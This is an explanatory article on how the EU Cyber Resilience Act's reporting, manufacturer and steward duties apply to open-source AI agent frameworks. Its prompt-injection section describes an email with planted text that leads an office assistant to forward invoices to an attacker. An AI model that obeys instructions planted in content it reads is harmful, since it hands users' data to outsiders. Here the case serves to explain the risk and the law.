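# Vulnerability reporting duties for open-source AI agent frameworks under EU product law

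## Agent frameworks, software vulnerabilities and the Cyber Resilience Act in outline

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) is a European Union regulation on the security of software and connected hardware. Since 11 September 2026 it has required manufacturers to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in one of their products. The central term in the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), "product with digital elements", covers nearly any software or hardware that connects to a device or network, together with the remote data processing it needs to work. This is much wider than the Act's examples, such as baby monitors, smart door locks and mobile apps.

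Agent frameworks fit that description. They are software libraries and platforms that let a language model plan, call tools and act in several steps. Much of this code is free and open source, so anyone may read, use, change and redistribute it. Its publishers include volunteers, foundations, start-ups and large companies, and the CRA treats them very differently.

### From a request to an action

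A language model takes in text and produces text. An agent framework is the code around the model that turns some of that output into actions. Suppose an employee asks an office assistant to find last week's invoice from the printing company and put the due date in the calendar. The framework assembles a prompt from this request, the developer's standing instructions and a list of available tools, each with a name and a description of the inputs it needs. It sends the prompt to the model, which often runs on the servers of a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The model returns a short piece of structured text containing the name of the mail-search tool and the words to search for.

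The framework passes this to a tool library, a package or server that gives an agent one or more abilities, in this case reading mail. The tool library logs in to the outside mail service with the employee's credentials, runs the search and returns the messages. The framework adds their text to the prompt and calls the model again, and this time the output names the calendar tool and a date. The loop runs until the model produces an ordinary reply or the framework reaches its step limit.

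Ordinary code carries out every action, with whatever permissions the employee has given it. The model, framework, tool library and mail service may come from four different suppliers, with a fifth company building the assistant. If that company markets the assistant as its own product, it is an integrator, a manufacturer that builds someone else's component into its product.

The code comes in several forms. An orchestration library, such as LangChain or CrewAI, is a package that programmers import into their own program to run the loop. A tool server is a separate program that offers tools to any agent that connects to it, usually through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic published in 2024. GitHub's tool server, for example, lets agents work with code repositories. Visual builders, such as Langflow and Flowise, provide a web page where the user draws an agent as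 boxes joined by lines, and then run the loop.

Hosted platforms such as LangChain's LangSmith or Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, which can run a customer's agents on the provider's machines, have a different legal position. *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025), by European Commission staff, does not treat a standalone online service as a product with digital elements. Such a service comes under the CRA only when it does the remote processing that a manufacturer's product needs, and that manufacturer is responsible for it.

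### Prompt injection and ordinary flaws

In a prompt injection, an attacker places text where a language model will read it, so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. In the invoice example, the attacker only has to send the employee an email that includes, among ordinary sentences, a request for AI assistants to forward recent invoices to an outside address. The mail search finds the message and the framework adds it to the prompt. The prompt now contains two sets of instructions, and nothing reliably marks which came from the employee. If the model outputs a call to the forwarding tool, the framework executes it with the employee's permissions, even though all the code has run as its programmers intended.

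Database programmers faced a similar problem decades ago and largely solved it by sending commands and data through separate channels. Language models do not separate the two as firmly. Developers can make a prompt injection less likely to succeed, or limit what the agent can do if one succeeds, but they cannot issue a patch that eliminates the problem. The Cyber Resilience Act is written mostly for flaws that can be fixed, so it fits prompt injection awkwardly.

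Agent frameworks also have ordinary software flaws, which a programmer can find and correct. In 2025, researchers at the security company Horizon3.ai described one in Langflow. Part of its web interface ran code from anyone who could reach the server, even if they had not logged in. The developers fixed the flaw in version 1.3.0 by requiring a login.

Such repairs usually follow a routine. Someone finds the flaw by reading the code, testing it or noticing an attack, and reports it privately to the maintainers, the people who control a project's code and releases. The maintainers reproduce the problem, write a fix and agree with the finder on a date for going public; many finders set a limit of about ninety days. This process, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, aims to let users install a fix by the time attackers can read about the flaw. The flaw also gets a number, such as CVE-2025-3248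 for the Langflow flaw, in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a public catalogue that the American non-profit MITRE started in 1999. Suppliers, users and security scanning tools can then all identify the flaw by the same number.

Installing a fix often takes longer than developing it. A company may not know that a product it bought contains Langflow. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added CVE-2025-3248 to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in May 2025, weeks after the corrected version came out.

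The CRA turns parts of this routine into law. Manufacturers must have a coordinated disclosure policy and a contact point that users can reach easily. An integrator that finds a vulnerability in a component, open source or not, must report it to the component's maintainer and share any fix it has written. When a vulnerability reported to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is publicly known and has a fix, the agency adds it to a European database with the manufacturer's agreement.

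The 24-hour duty is the CRA's main departure from coordinated disclosure, in which the maintainers and the finder can keep a flaw to themselves until a fix is ready, without telling any public authority. Under the CRA, once attackers are exploiting the flaw, the manufacturer must notify ENISA and a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT), whether or not a fix exists. The law partly accommodates coordinated disclosure by letting the CSIRT temporarily withhold the report from its counterparts in other member states when such a disclosure is under way.

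### Security as a condition of sale

The CRA regulates the cybersecurity of products, whereas the earlier NIS2 Directive regulates that of organisations, covering operators of essential services and larger cloud providers. Like long-standing EU laws on toys and machinery, the CRA sets requirements for the whole internal market that the maker must meet before a product goes on sale. A product that meets them can move freely within that market, and member states may not add their own cybersecurity conditions for its sale.

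A manufacturer first assesses the product's cybersecurity risks. It then designs the product to meet the "essential cybersecurity requirements" in the CRA's first annex, writes technical documentation and carries out a conformity assessment, which checks the product and the manufacturer's procedures against those requirements. The manufacturer may do this check itself if the product is outside the CRA's lists of "important" and "critical" categories. Listed products must go through stricter procedures, which often involve an outside body. However, a manufacturer of open-source software may do the check itself even for products in the important categories, provided that it publishes the technical documentation.

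The manufacturer then signs a declaration of conformity, taking responsibility for the product's compliance, and affixes the CE marking, which also appears on toys and phone chargers. Because software has no casing, its marking goes on the declaration or on the product's website.

A manufacturer can show compliance more easily by following a harmonised standard, a technical standard whose reference the Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must then presume that the product meets the requirements the standard covers. This option was not yet available for the CRA in the autumn of 2026. Fermigier (2026) found no harmonised standard for it in the Official Journal in *Cyber Resilience Act*, an article written for the French free-software site LinuxFr.org two days after the reporting duty began.

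Much of the CRA concerns what happens after the sale. The manufacturer must handle vulnerabilities throughout the support period, which is at least five years unless people are likely to use the product for less time. Each security update must stay available for at least ten years. If the product turns out not to meet the requirements, the manufacturer must correct it, withdraw it from sale or recall it.

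National market surveillance authorities enforce these obligations. They can demand the technical documentation and impose fines or request that they be imposed. CSIRTs also give them the information they need from vulnerability reports, so a manufacturer that reports an exploited flaw is supplying information to the bodies that police its compliance. The CRA reduces this risk slightly by providing that reporting alone does not increase anyone's liability.

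These manufacturer duties apply only if someone supplies the product in the course of a commercial activity. Whether they apply to a framework that anyone can download free of charge depends almost entirely on that condition.

### From the 2022 proposal to the 2027 deadline

The Commission proposed the CRA in September 2022, and open-source developers were immediately alarmed. Fermigier recalls that their main concern was the term "commercial activity". The proposal exempted open-source software only outside such activity, which it described broadly enough that charging for technical support could count. A maintainer who gave away a library and earned some money helping companies use it could not be sure of being exempt. Without the exemption, the maintainer would need risk assessments, technical documentation and a CE marking, even though the library itself earned nothing.

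Parliament and the Council narrowed the test. In the final text, open-source software counts as commercial only if its manufacturer monetises it. A manufacturer can do this by charging for the software, by using it as a platform for earning money from other services, or by making the processing of personal data a condition of use, unless the data are used only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Financial support from companies, code contributions from their staff and regular releases do not by themselves make software commercial. The CRA does not apply to people who contribute code to projects that are not under their responsibility.

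The legislators also created a legal role, the open-source software steward, for foundations and companies that give sustained support to open-source software without being its manufacturer. Stewards have lighter duties than manufacturers and face no fines.

Parliament and the Council adopted the Regulation on 23 October 2024, and it entered into force on 10 December 2024. Its rules on the outside bodies that check conformity have applied since 11 June 2026, and the reporting duty has applied since 11 September 2026. Nearly everything else, including the security requirements, the CE marking and the duty to handle vulnerabilities, applies from 11 December 2027.

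ENISA opened the Single Reporting Platform, the online system for filing the reports, on the day the reporting duty began, according to *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), an article on cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide to the law. The duty extends to products already on the market. For the first fifteen months, a manufacturer must report an exploited vulnerability and tell the affected users about it, but the CRA does not yet oblige the manufacturer to repair the flaw.

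### Which texts carry weight

A maintainer can find out how the Regulation applies to a project from four kinds of text, which differ in authority. The articles and annexes of the Regulation are binding law in every member state. The 130 recitals, the numbered paragraphs of its preamble, explain the purpose of the articles. Courts use them to interpret unclear articles, but a recital cannot override an article or create a duty by itself. This matters for open source because much of the relief that developers won is in the recitals. The article that defines "making available on the market" uses the term "commercial activity" without explaining it; the passages on monetisation, company funding and regular releases are all in recitals 15 and 18.

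Article 26 of the CRA required the Commission to produce guidance on the Regulation, which it issued as C(2026) 5252. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the guidance began as a draft of 3 March 2026, went through a public consultation and was published on 27 July. The final document runs to more than 80 pages. The European Commission's announcement, *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*, counts 67 practical examples and describes the guidance as non-binding. The law firm Jones Day, in its *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), nevertheless expects market surveillance authorities and the outside assessment bodies to look to it for a consistent reading of the rules.

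The Commission's FAQ ranks lowest in authority. Commission staff wrote it, and they state in its opening lines that it does not represent the Commission's official position and that only the Court of Justice can interpret EU law authoritatively. The FAQ first appeared in December 2025. Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026) records a newer version from 1 July 2026, so copies of the January text are out of date.

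The difference between guidance and law matters in Fermigier's example of a company that sells one edition of its software and gives another away. The Commission's July 2026 guidance lets the company be the manufacturer of the paid edition and the steward of the free one. Fermigier welcomes this result but finds no basis for it in any language version of the Regulation, and notes that the Commission can revise its guidance. Market surveillance authorities will probably accept the guidance's reading, but a court could interpret the Regulation differently.

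## When a free agent framework counts as a product on the EU market

To find out whether the CRA's manufacturer duties apply to an agent framework, its publisher has to check several definitions in Article 3 and the passages on "commercial activity" in recitals 15 and 18. Most of the definitions are fairly easy to apply to agent software. The difficult cases concern money, especially where a company gives a framework away and earns its income from something it sells alongside it.

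### Code as a product

The European Union's *Article 3 Definitions* (2024) defines a product with digital elements, in Article 3(1), to include components that a supplier places on the market separately, as well as complete programs and devices. An orchestration library can therefore be a product even though it does nothing until a programmer builds it into something else.

Frameworks usually reach users as readable Python or JavaScript, not as compiled programs. This does not affect whether they count as products, according to the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), the March draft of the July 2026 guidance. The draft excludes sample code in tutorials and unfinished code that developers share for testing. The example agents that many publishers keep in their repositories would therefore not count, even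 where the framework does.

Article 2(1) adds that the product's intended or reasonably foreseeable use must include a direct or indirect data connection to a device or network. A framework that calls a model over the internet meets this condition. One that runs entirely on a single computer probably does too, because recital 9 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) includes pipes, files and application programming interfaces among the ways products connect. For example, tool servers on the user's machine commonly exchange messages with the agent through a pipe.

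### Installed software and software accessed over the web

The European Commission's July 2026 guidance distinguishes software that users obtain and run on their own systems from software that they only reach over a network. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the guidance gives a phone app as an example of a product and a web application used only through a browser as an example of something that is not. Browser extensions and other software packaged for local installation are products, but ordinary websites are not unless they support a product's functions. Lewis Silkin (2026), another law firm, quotes the Commission as saying that software that runs remotely and "is merely accessed by the user" is not a product "on that basis alone". The Commission's March draft was looser and described download and remote access together as ways of making software available.

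The user's side presumably includes a company's own servers. A company that installs Langflow on its server has obtained software, even if its employees use it in a browser. If the company instead opens an account with a provider that runs Langflow, it has bought a service. GitHub offers its tool server both as a program to install and as a hosted service.

A remote service can still come under the CRA as part of a product. Article 3(2) sets three conditions for remote data processing: the processing happens at a distance, the manufacturer developed the software for it or took responsibility for its development, and the product could not perform one of its functions without the processing.

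Suppose the maker of an office assistant sells it as a program for laptops and keeps each employee's past conversations on its own server. If the program cannot recall them any other way, the server's software is remote data processing, and the maker must secure it along with the program. The language model, which another company built and runs, fails the second condition, because Recital 12 excludes cloud services designed and developed outside the manufacturer's responsibility. The model is therefore outside the product even though the assistant depends on it. The manufacturer's internal systems are also outside the product. Orrick mentions the pipelines that build new releases and the servers that distribute security updates.

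### What the CRA means by open source

Under Article 3(48), software counts as free and open-source if its source code is "openly shared" and its licence lets everyone access, use, modify and redistribute it.

A licence that reserves some uses for the publisher fails the first condition. For example, n8n, a workflow builder that many people use to assemble agents, has a Sustainable Use License that lets a company run and modify the code for internal purposes but not sell copies. n8n is therefore probably not open source under the CRA, even though anyone can read its code on GitHub. The Commission has not listed acceptable licences, so publishers with unusual terms have to compare them with the definition themselves.

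The second condition excludes publishers who use a standard open licence but give the source only to paying customers. After the public consultation, the Commission accepted that code can be public either "upstream", in the original project, or "downstream", in a version that someone else built from it. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, had asked for a broader definition and welcomes this one in *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* (2026).

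### Supply in the course of a commercial activity

Article 3(22) defines making a product available on the market as supplying it for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, for payment or "free of charge". Article 3(21) defines placing it on the market as doing this for the first time.

The European Commission's draft guidance gives the example of a company that first offers version 1.0.0 of a program on 1 January 2028. Every copy counts as placed on the market that day, even one that a customer buys two weeks later. Version 1.0.1 keeps the same date unless it substantially modifies the program, so a framework with weekly releases is not placed on the market again every week. Orrick reports that the final guidance treats variants with different components or functions as separate products, so a paid edition that differs from the free one in these ways would be a separate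 product.

The words "free of charge" mean that a price of zero does not by itself keep software outside the CRA. In EU product law generally, a commercial activity is supply in a business-related context. Authorities assess this case by case, considering factors such as how regularly the supplier provides the product and the supplier's intentions. A company that gives away a closed-source agent app as part of its business can easily meet that test. Recital 18 is more generous to publishers of open-source software, whose supply counts as commercial only if they also monetise the software. A publisher with a licence like n8n's cannot rely on that recital.

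The CRA does not define "monetise", but recital 15 gives several signs of it, which the Commission has turned into practical rules. The clearest sign is charging for the software, and charging for only some of its features is enough. A publisher who sells an edition places that edition on the market even if a free version does the same things. The same applies to an edition whose price includes technical help.

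If anyone can download and install the software without paying, however, the publisher may sell optional support separately, such as training, consultancy or installation help. This is more lenient than recital 15, which treats charging more than actual costs for technical support as a sign of commercial activity. The Commission reconciles the two by asking whether access to the software, including its maintenance, depends on payment. For individuals who bundle support with access, the European Commission's draft counts reasonable living expenses among the actual costs. Maintainers had been unsure about this. The ORC WG's *Open source projects* (2025), a set of draft answers from a working group on open-source compliance, includes a note that the group was waiting to hear whether a developer's working hours could count.

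Recital 15 treats donations that exceed the software's costs as a sign of commercial activity, unless they are accepted without the intention of making a profit. According to Orrick, the Commission does not infer such an intention from a donation link, even when the money exceeds the costs. The exemption ends when a donation is effectively a payment for the software, as in one of the draft's examples, where a publisher provides downloadable releases and security updates only to donors. A maintainer who gave sponsors each security fix a month early would come close to this. Public funding alone does not make a project commercial either, as Open Source For You's *EU Clarifies CRA Rules For Non Commercial Open Source* notes.

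A publisher can also monetise software by requiring users to provide personal data for purposes such as marketing. Many agent frameworks send usage statistics to their publishers. If the statistics contain no personal data, or the user can switch them off, the publisher is not making personal data a condition of use. It probably is if its visual builder will not start until the user registers an email address, which the publisher then uses for marketing.

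The remaining indication, "providing a software platform through which the manufacturer monetises other services", is the hardest to apply to agent frameworks. The European Commission's draft illustrates it with two free open-source apps, both of which it treats as being on the market. One is a marketplace through which users buy goods. The other is a VPN, which routes users' internet traffic through the publisher's servers and lets them pay for additional servers.

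Not-for-profit organisations are exempt from these rules if they use their earnings after costs only for not-for-profit purposes. In the draft's example, the publisher of a foundation-style browser project does not place the browser on the market, even though the project earns money from search engine partnerships.

### Components that others build into their products

Most orchestration and tool libraries are components for other people's software. Under recital 18, supplying an open-source component of this kind counts as making it available on the market only if "the component is monetised by its original manufacturer".

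Under this rule, the publisher of a free framework does not become a manufacturer just because other companies sell assistants built on it, even if hundreds do. Those companies are responsible for their own products and must take care in choosing components. The rule does not protect a publisher that earns money from the framework itself.

OSADL, a German cooperative of companies that use open-source software in industry, considers the case of a firm that publishes a component for use with its own products. Its *In which cases does the CRA apply when own software is offered* (2026) concludes that the firm probably supplies the component commercially only if it also distributes it for a fee outside the public repository. OSADL last revised this answer in April 2026, before the final guidance. Its reading leaves very little room for monetisation through other services, which recital 15 expressly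 includes.

The component rule fits visual builders such as Langflow less well because people also use them directly as applications. The general test for open-source software applies to these builders and will usually give the same result.

### Who is responsible when many people contribute

Article 3(13) of the CRA defines the manufacturer as the person or organisation that develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name or trademark, whether for payment, for monetisation or free of charge. A popular framework can have thousands of contributors, and the CRA exempts those who are not responsible for the software. Orrick reports that the Commission, in its July guidance, assigns responsibility to those who publish the software and exercise primary control over its development, releases and distribution. Under the March draft, technical permission to change the code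 is not enough to make someone responsible. A volunteer who can merge changes into a company's framework but has no say over releases or the project's direction is still a contributor.

Suppose an engineer at a database company writes a connector that links a framework to the company's service and submits it to the framework's repository. If the framework's publisher accepts the connector and ships it in the next release, the publisher is responsible for it. If the database company instead publishes the connector as a separate package and decides on its releases, the database company is responsible. Someone who copies a framework and continues it under a new name is also responsible for the copy. In each case, the responsible person or company is a manufacturer only if they also supply the software commercially.

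The guidance is less helpful when three or four people run a framework together without a company or association, since "primary control" may not belong to any one of them. If nobody monetises the framework, it has no manufacturer, so this hardly matters. If one of them starts selling an edition under their own name, that person is the manufacturer of that edition.

### Whether a paid service monetises the free framework beside it

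Many agent frameworks come from companies that need revenue and look for it in hosting, monitoring or model use. The argument that such a company monetises its free framework has five steps:

1. Open-source software is on the market if its manufacturer supplies it and monetises it, and under recital 15 an intention to monetise can be enough to make the supply commercial.
2. One way to monetise software is to provide it as a platform through which the manufacturer earns money from other services.
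3. A company that publishes a free framework and sells a hosted service for it intends the framework to bring customers to the service. It recommends the service in the documentation and builds a connection to it into the code.
4. Money from those customers is money that the company earns through the framework.
5. The company therefore monetises the framework and is its manufacturer.

The Commission treats a free VPN app as being on the market because users can pay for more servers. A free framework whose users can pay for hosted monitoring looks much the same.

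On the contrary reading, the fourth step fails because a company earns money "through" software only when customers use that software to obtain or use the paid service. The VPN's customers use their extra servers through the app. A framework's users may run agents for years without the monitoring service, and those who want it can sign up on a website under a separate contract, so for them the framework worked as an advertisement.

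Two other examples in the European Commission's draft support this reading. In the first, a company publishes a free JavaScript library for building user interfaces and also uses it in a product it sells. In the second, the seller of an operating system publishes free libraries as reference implementations for that system's users. The libraries presumably help their publishers' sales, but the Commission does not regard them as monetised and treats each publisher only as a steward.

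Recital 19 also supports the contrary reading, since the stewards it describes include entities that develop and publish open-source software "in a business context". Companies seldom maintain free software for years without expecting some commercial benefit. If that expectation were enough, hardly any company could be a steward. DIGITALEUROPE's *Developing guidelines for the Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), a position paper from the technology industry's trade association, goes further, proposing that agreeing to a licence without payment should never amount to placing software on the market. That proposal is hard to reconcile with Article 3(22), which expressly covers supply free of charge.

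Orrick reports that under the July guidance, free software can be on the market if it is used to monetise other products or services, but the mere option to buy support or professional services separately does not place it on the market. Hosted monitoring falls somewhere between these cases, and the March draft has no example of it. The contrary reading is probably better, because it explains all the draft's examples and leaves companies a real chance of being stewards. On that reading, the most important facts are whether the framework works without the paid service and whether it connects equally well to a competitor's. Still, a market surveillance authority could put more weight on the publisher's intention, and recital 15 would give that approach some support.

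### Five cases

A volunteer who publishes a tool library that lets agents read calendars, under an open licence and with a donation link, has no obligations under the CRA. The European Commission's draft reaches the same conclusion about an individual whose library a manufacturer downloads from a public package repository, and the repository has no obligations either. The volunteer still has none if a company pays for a new feature that the volunteer then releases to everyone. If the volunteer sold an extended version, they would become the manufacturer of that version. Setting up a company to run the project could also create obligations, even if it earned nothing, because a company, unlike an individual, can be a steward.

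The start-up with a free framework and a paid monitoring service resembles LangChain. In 2025 LangChain's library was available under the permissive, open-source MIT licence, and the company charged for its monitoring service, LangSmith, by number of users and volume of recorded agent activity. The library runs without LangSmith, and LangSmith also accepts data from agents built with other frameworks. On those facts, the company probably does not monetise the library, which makes it a steward at most.

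The answer could change if a start-up moved a basic function, such as resuming an interrupted agent, into its paid service, or put an upgrade button in the free software, because the framework would then look more like the VPN app. If the framework is a product and one of its functions depends on the start-up's own hosted service, that service is remote data processing, and the start-up has to secure both the framework and the service.

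Anyone who sells a paid enterprise edition that customers install themselves is clearly a manufacturer. Flowise did this in 2025, with most of its code under the open Apache 2.0 licence and the enterprise functions under a commercial one. The Commission treats the free and paid editions as different products, even if their code is almost identical, so a company can be a steward rather than a manufacturer of its free edition. If the seller is an individual, the CRA does not apply to the free edition. If the paid edition's licence forbids redistribution, that edition is not open source, and its manufacturer cannot use the easier conformity assessment for open-source software.

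Some companies sell only an add-on, such as single sign-on, for a framework that is otherwise free. Orrick reports that a module is a product in its own right if the manufacturer sells it separately. The free framework probably does not count as placed on the market. This is somewhat uncertain because the March draft also treats charging for "certain of its features" as placing the software itself on the market, and customers may well see single sign-on as a feature of the framework.

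A cloud company's free agent kit is a closer case than the start-up's framework. Google released its Agent Development Kit in 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence. The kit works most smoothly with Google's Gemini models but can also call other suppliers' models. An agent needs a model to work, and the model's owner may charge for the requests it sends at each step. If a kit worked only with its publisher's paid models, customers would be using the paid service through the free software, as they do with the VPN, and the publisher would probably be a manufacturer. Its model service could then be remote data processing, since the company developed it and the kit would not work without it.

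A kit that also runs with competitors' models, or with a model on the user's own computer, is more like the operating system seller's free libraries, so its publisher is probably a steward. Default settings make this less certain, because a kit that supports twenty suppliers can still send nearly every new user to its publisher's models.

A hosted-only agent builder is not a product, however much it costs, because its customers install nothing. The CRA therefore places no duties on its provider for the builder, although the NIS2 Directive covers cloud providers of medium size and above. The provider may also give customers something to install, such as a browser extension that lets the agent click through web pages, or a connector to files on the customer's network. If the provider supplies the extension commercially, the extension is a product, and the hosted builder is its remote data processing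 to the extent that the extension needs it. Publishing the extension as open source would probably not change this, because an extension that works only with a paid builder earns money for the provider in the same way that the VPN does for its publisher.

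## The open-source software steward and its duties

A company or foundation that publishes an agent framework without monetising it may be the framework's steward, but is not its manufacturer. The legislators created the steward role because much commercial software depends on open-source code that nobody places on the market. OSADL's *What are “Open Source Stewards” in the scope of the CRA?* says that the Apache Software Foundation and KDE e.V., the association behind a Linux desktop, are very probably stewards. For agent software, the main candidates are start-ups, large technology companies and the Linux Foundation, an American non-profit that hosts open-source projects.

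### The elements of the definition

Article 3(14) of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act defines an open-source software steward as a legal person, "other than a manufacturer", that aims to provide systematic, lasting support for the development of specific open-source products intended for commercial activities. The steward must also ensure the viability of those products.

A legal person is an organisation with rights and duties of its own, such as a company, a foundation or a registered association. Under Article 3(14), only a legal person can be a steward, whereas Article 3(13) allows a manufacturer to be a "natural or legal person". Someone who maintains a framework alone therefore cannot be its steward. In *FAQ*, on an Eclipse Foundation mailing list about the CRA, tobie quotes a participant who had settled the point with Benjamin Bögel, a Commission official. Bögel said that the CRA follows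 continental usage, in which a person is either natural or legal. Bursell, who co-chairs a policy group at the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), part of the Linux Foundation, took "legal person" to include individuals, as it can in British usage. Maintainers who work together without founding an association are usually in the same position as a lone maintainer, although national law decides when a group becomes a legal person.

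Recital 19 gives examples of sustained support: running a collaboration platform, hosting source code, governing a project and steering its development. GitHub hosts nearly every agent framework, but this does not make it their steward, because it offers its service to everyone without aiming to support specific projects, and most frameworks could move to another host.

The European Commission's March draft counts non-technical work as support, including managing a project's brand, organising events and collecting donations. An organisation that collects donations for dozens of small tool libraries could therefore be the steward of those that would fail without it. The Cybersecurity Coalition wanted the Commission to exempt organisations that give only incidental support, and regrets that the final guidance does not. The definition of a steward still excludes some of these organisations.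 For example, a company that occasionally sends a bug fix neither supports the framework systematically nor ensures its viability. In one of the draft's examples, a company regularly contributes code and developers' time to another company's project and sells technical support for it, yet has no duties for that project.

The CRA does not define viability. Recital 19 refers to organisations that play "a main role" in ensuring it, which is less demanding than the article's "ensures" and allows for two stewards of one project. A practical test is whether users would still get releases and security fixes if the organisation withdrew.

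The condition that the software is "intended for commercial activities" is easier to meet. Under recital 19, it covers software ultimately meant for integration into commercial services or monetised products. Software meets the condition if it receives regular code contributions or funding from manufacturers that build it into their products. Almost any popular framework qualifies, but an experimental agent that a university publishes with a research paper probably does not. Because the recital includes commercial services, a framework that companies use only to run hosted agents can have a steward, even though the hosted agents are not products under the CRA.

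An organisation has to answer these questions separately for each project. A foundation with forty projects may be the steward of ten and have no duties for the rest. The answers can also change over time. In its guide for stewards, OpenSSF advises an organisation that ends its sustained support to tell the project and its users, because the organisation may no longer be the steward. If the organisation starts to monetise the software, it becomes the manufacturer from that point, but not of the versions it supported earlier as a steward.

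### Projects without a steward

Most open-source projects have no steward because no company or foundation supports them. The German technology site heise reports this, citing a white paper by the open-source compliance working group ORC WG. Bursell says that leading a project, even as its chief maintainer, does not make someone a steward by default. According to a summary of a talk by Bögel that tobie quotes on the mailing list, decentralised development without a steward has no role under the CRA.

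Nobody therefore has to write a security policy for a volunteer's calendar library, answer an authority's questions about it or report an exploited flaw in it. Companies that build the library into their products still have duties for those products.

An organisation that already meets the definition of a steward is one whether or not it accepts the title, because the role depends on what the organisation does. A project can still decline a foundation's help, but Bursell and OpenSSF both describe stewardship itself as something a project may or may not want.

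### A policy, cooperation and limited reporting

Article 24 sets out the steward's duties. Under Article 24(1), the steward must adopt a cybersecurity policy and document it so that others can verify it. The policy must encourage the project's developers to build secure software, handle vulnerabilities effectively and report them voluntarily to the authorities. It must also cover documenting, addressing and remediating vulnerabilities, and promote information sharing about them within the open-source community. The steward may adapt the policy to its own legal and organisational arrangements, so a foundation with three employees does not need the procedures of a large company.

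OpenSSF reduces this requirement to a security file in the project's repository and a link for reporting vulnerabilities. Many agent frameworks already have both. But a file that only gives an email address would probably not be enough, because it does not explain how the developers assess a report, who prepares the fix or when they publish the details.

Rybczynska (2025) writes in *Understanding Open Source Stewards and the Cyber Resilience Act*, a post for the Eclipse Foundation, that the legislators pictured a steward that imposes a policy on a project, whereas many projects write their own and look to the foundation for coordination and servers. Article 24(1) can accommodate this if the steward adopts the project's policy and fills any gaps. The steward has to "foster" good practice, which is hard to read as a duty to guarantee that volunteers will follow the policy.

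Article 24(2) requires the steward to cooperate with market surveillance authorities, when they ask, to reduce the software's risks. If an authority gives reasons for requesting the policy, the steward must supply it in a language the authority can easily understand. Under Article 52, an authority that finds a breach of Article 24 must require the steward to correct it, but cannot impose a fine.

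The manufacturer's list is much longer:

| Matter | Manufacturer | Steward |
|---|---|---|
| Security of the product | Assesses the risks and meets the essential cybersecurity requirements | Encourages secure development through its policy |
| Proof of conformity | Writes technical documentation, carries out a conformity assessment and affixes the CE marking | Has no such duty and may not affix the CE marking |
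| Components from others | Checks them with due diligence | Has no such duty |
| Vulnerabilities | Handles them and supplies security updates throughout the support period | Sets out in its policy how developers should handle them |
| Exploited vulnerabilities | Reports those it learns of in its product | Reports those it learns of, to the extent that it is involved in development |
| Severe incidents | Reports those that affect the product's security | Reports those that affect development systems it provides |
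| Market surveillance | Supplies documentation and corrects, withdraws or recalls the product | Cooperates on request, supplies its policy and corrects breaches of Article 24 |

The CRA sets no support period for stewards, so a steward can stop maintaining a framework without breaching the regulation, even if hundreds of companies have built products on it.

### How the type of support affects reporting

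Article 24(3) extends parts of the manufacturer's reporting duty to stewards. The European Commission's draft derives three levels of duty from it, depending on the help the steward gives. Rico's *Update to the Stewards white paper* announced that the ORC WG's paper had adopted the same model.

A steward that gives only non-technical help, such as managing a trademark, does not have to report anything. If a researcher tells the steward that attackers are exploiting a flaw, it should pass the information to the maintainers in line with its policy and consider a voluntary report.

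A steward that provides infrastructure, such as code repositories or signing keys, must report severe incidents affecting those systems. Suppose an attacker breaks into a foundation's build server and inserts password-stealing code into a tool library. The foundation has to report the break-in and, where appropriate, inform users, such as by public announcement. It does not have to report attacks that exploit an ordinary programming error in the same library.

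That duty arises only when the steward also contributes engineering work. The draft's examples include employing developers, reviewing or merging code, managing releases and handling vulnerability reports. A company that writes most of its own framework clearly meets this condition. A foundation that employs one security engineer to sort reports for thirty projects is a harder case, but the draft's wording covers the projects for which that engineer handles reports.

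Under the Commission's draft, a steward with engineers on the project is also expected to inform users about exploited vulnerabilities. This goes further than the Regulation, because Article 24(3) applies the Article 14(8) duty to inform users only where severe incidents affect the steward's development systems. Warning users is sensible in any case, but a steward that reported an exploited flaw to the authorities without announcing it would have a good argument that it had complied with the Regulation.

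Article 24(3) does not mention the paragraphs of Article 14 that set the reporting deadlines, but ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives stewards the same deadlines as manufacturers. This is probably right, since those paragraphs only describe how to make the reports that Article 24(3) requires.

### The start date

Stewards' duties begin on 11 December 2027, although some official wording suggests an earlier date. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet*, from July 2026, gives 11 September 2026 as the start of the manufacturers' duty, then states in the next sentence, without a date, that the CRA "also requires" stewards to report. A foundation could easily conclude that both duties began on the same day. Recital 126 could lead to the same mistake, because it gives the September date for "the reporting obligations" in general.

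Under Article 71, which the Swedish consultancy Springflod reproduces online in *Article 71 Entry into force and application*, stewards' reporting duties start on 11 December 2027, and a recital cannot change that date. Only Article 14 and the chapter on the bodies that check conformity apply earlier. Article 14 addresses manufacturers, and stewards have to report only because Article 24(3) extends that duty to them. Article 24 applies from the general date of 11 December 2027.

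OpenSSF's *Guide to the EU CRA Sept 11 Deadline for Manufacturers* (2026) gives the December date for stewards, and ENISA now does too. ENISA's FAQ (version of 15 October 2026) cites Article 71(2) for that date, and its *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* page describes the platform as open to stewards "once applicable".

Article 15, which covers voluntary reporting, does not apply early either, and ENISA plans to add it to the platform in a later phase. Until then, a steward that learns of an exploited flaw can still contact its national CSIRT directly. Companies that also sell an edition of their framework gain little from the later date, because an exploited flaw in the free edition will often be in the paid one too, where they already have to report it.

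### Holding both roles

The phrase "other than a manufacturer" is a problem for companies that sell some software and give other software away because, read literally, the English definition of a steward excludes any organisation that manufactures anything. The French version says "autre que le fabricant", or "other than the manufacturer", which Fermigier takes to mean the manufacturer of the supported products. On that reading, a company could be the manufacturer of one product and the steward of another, but not both for the same product.

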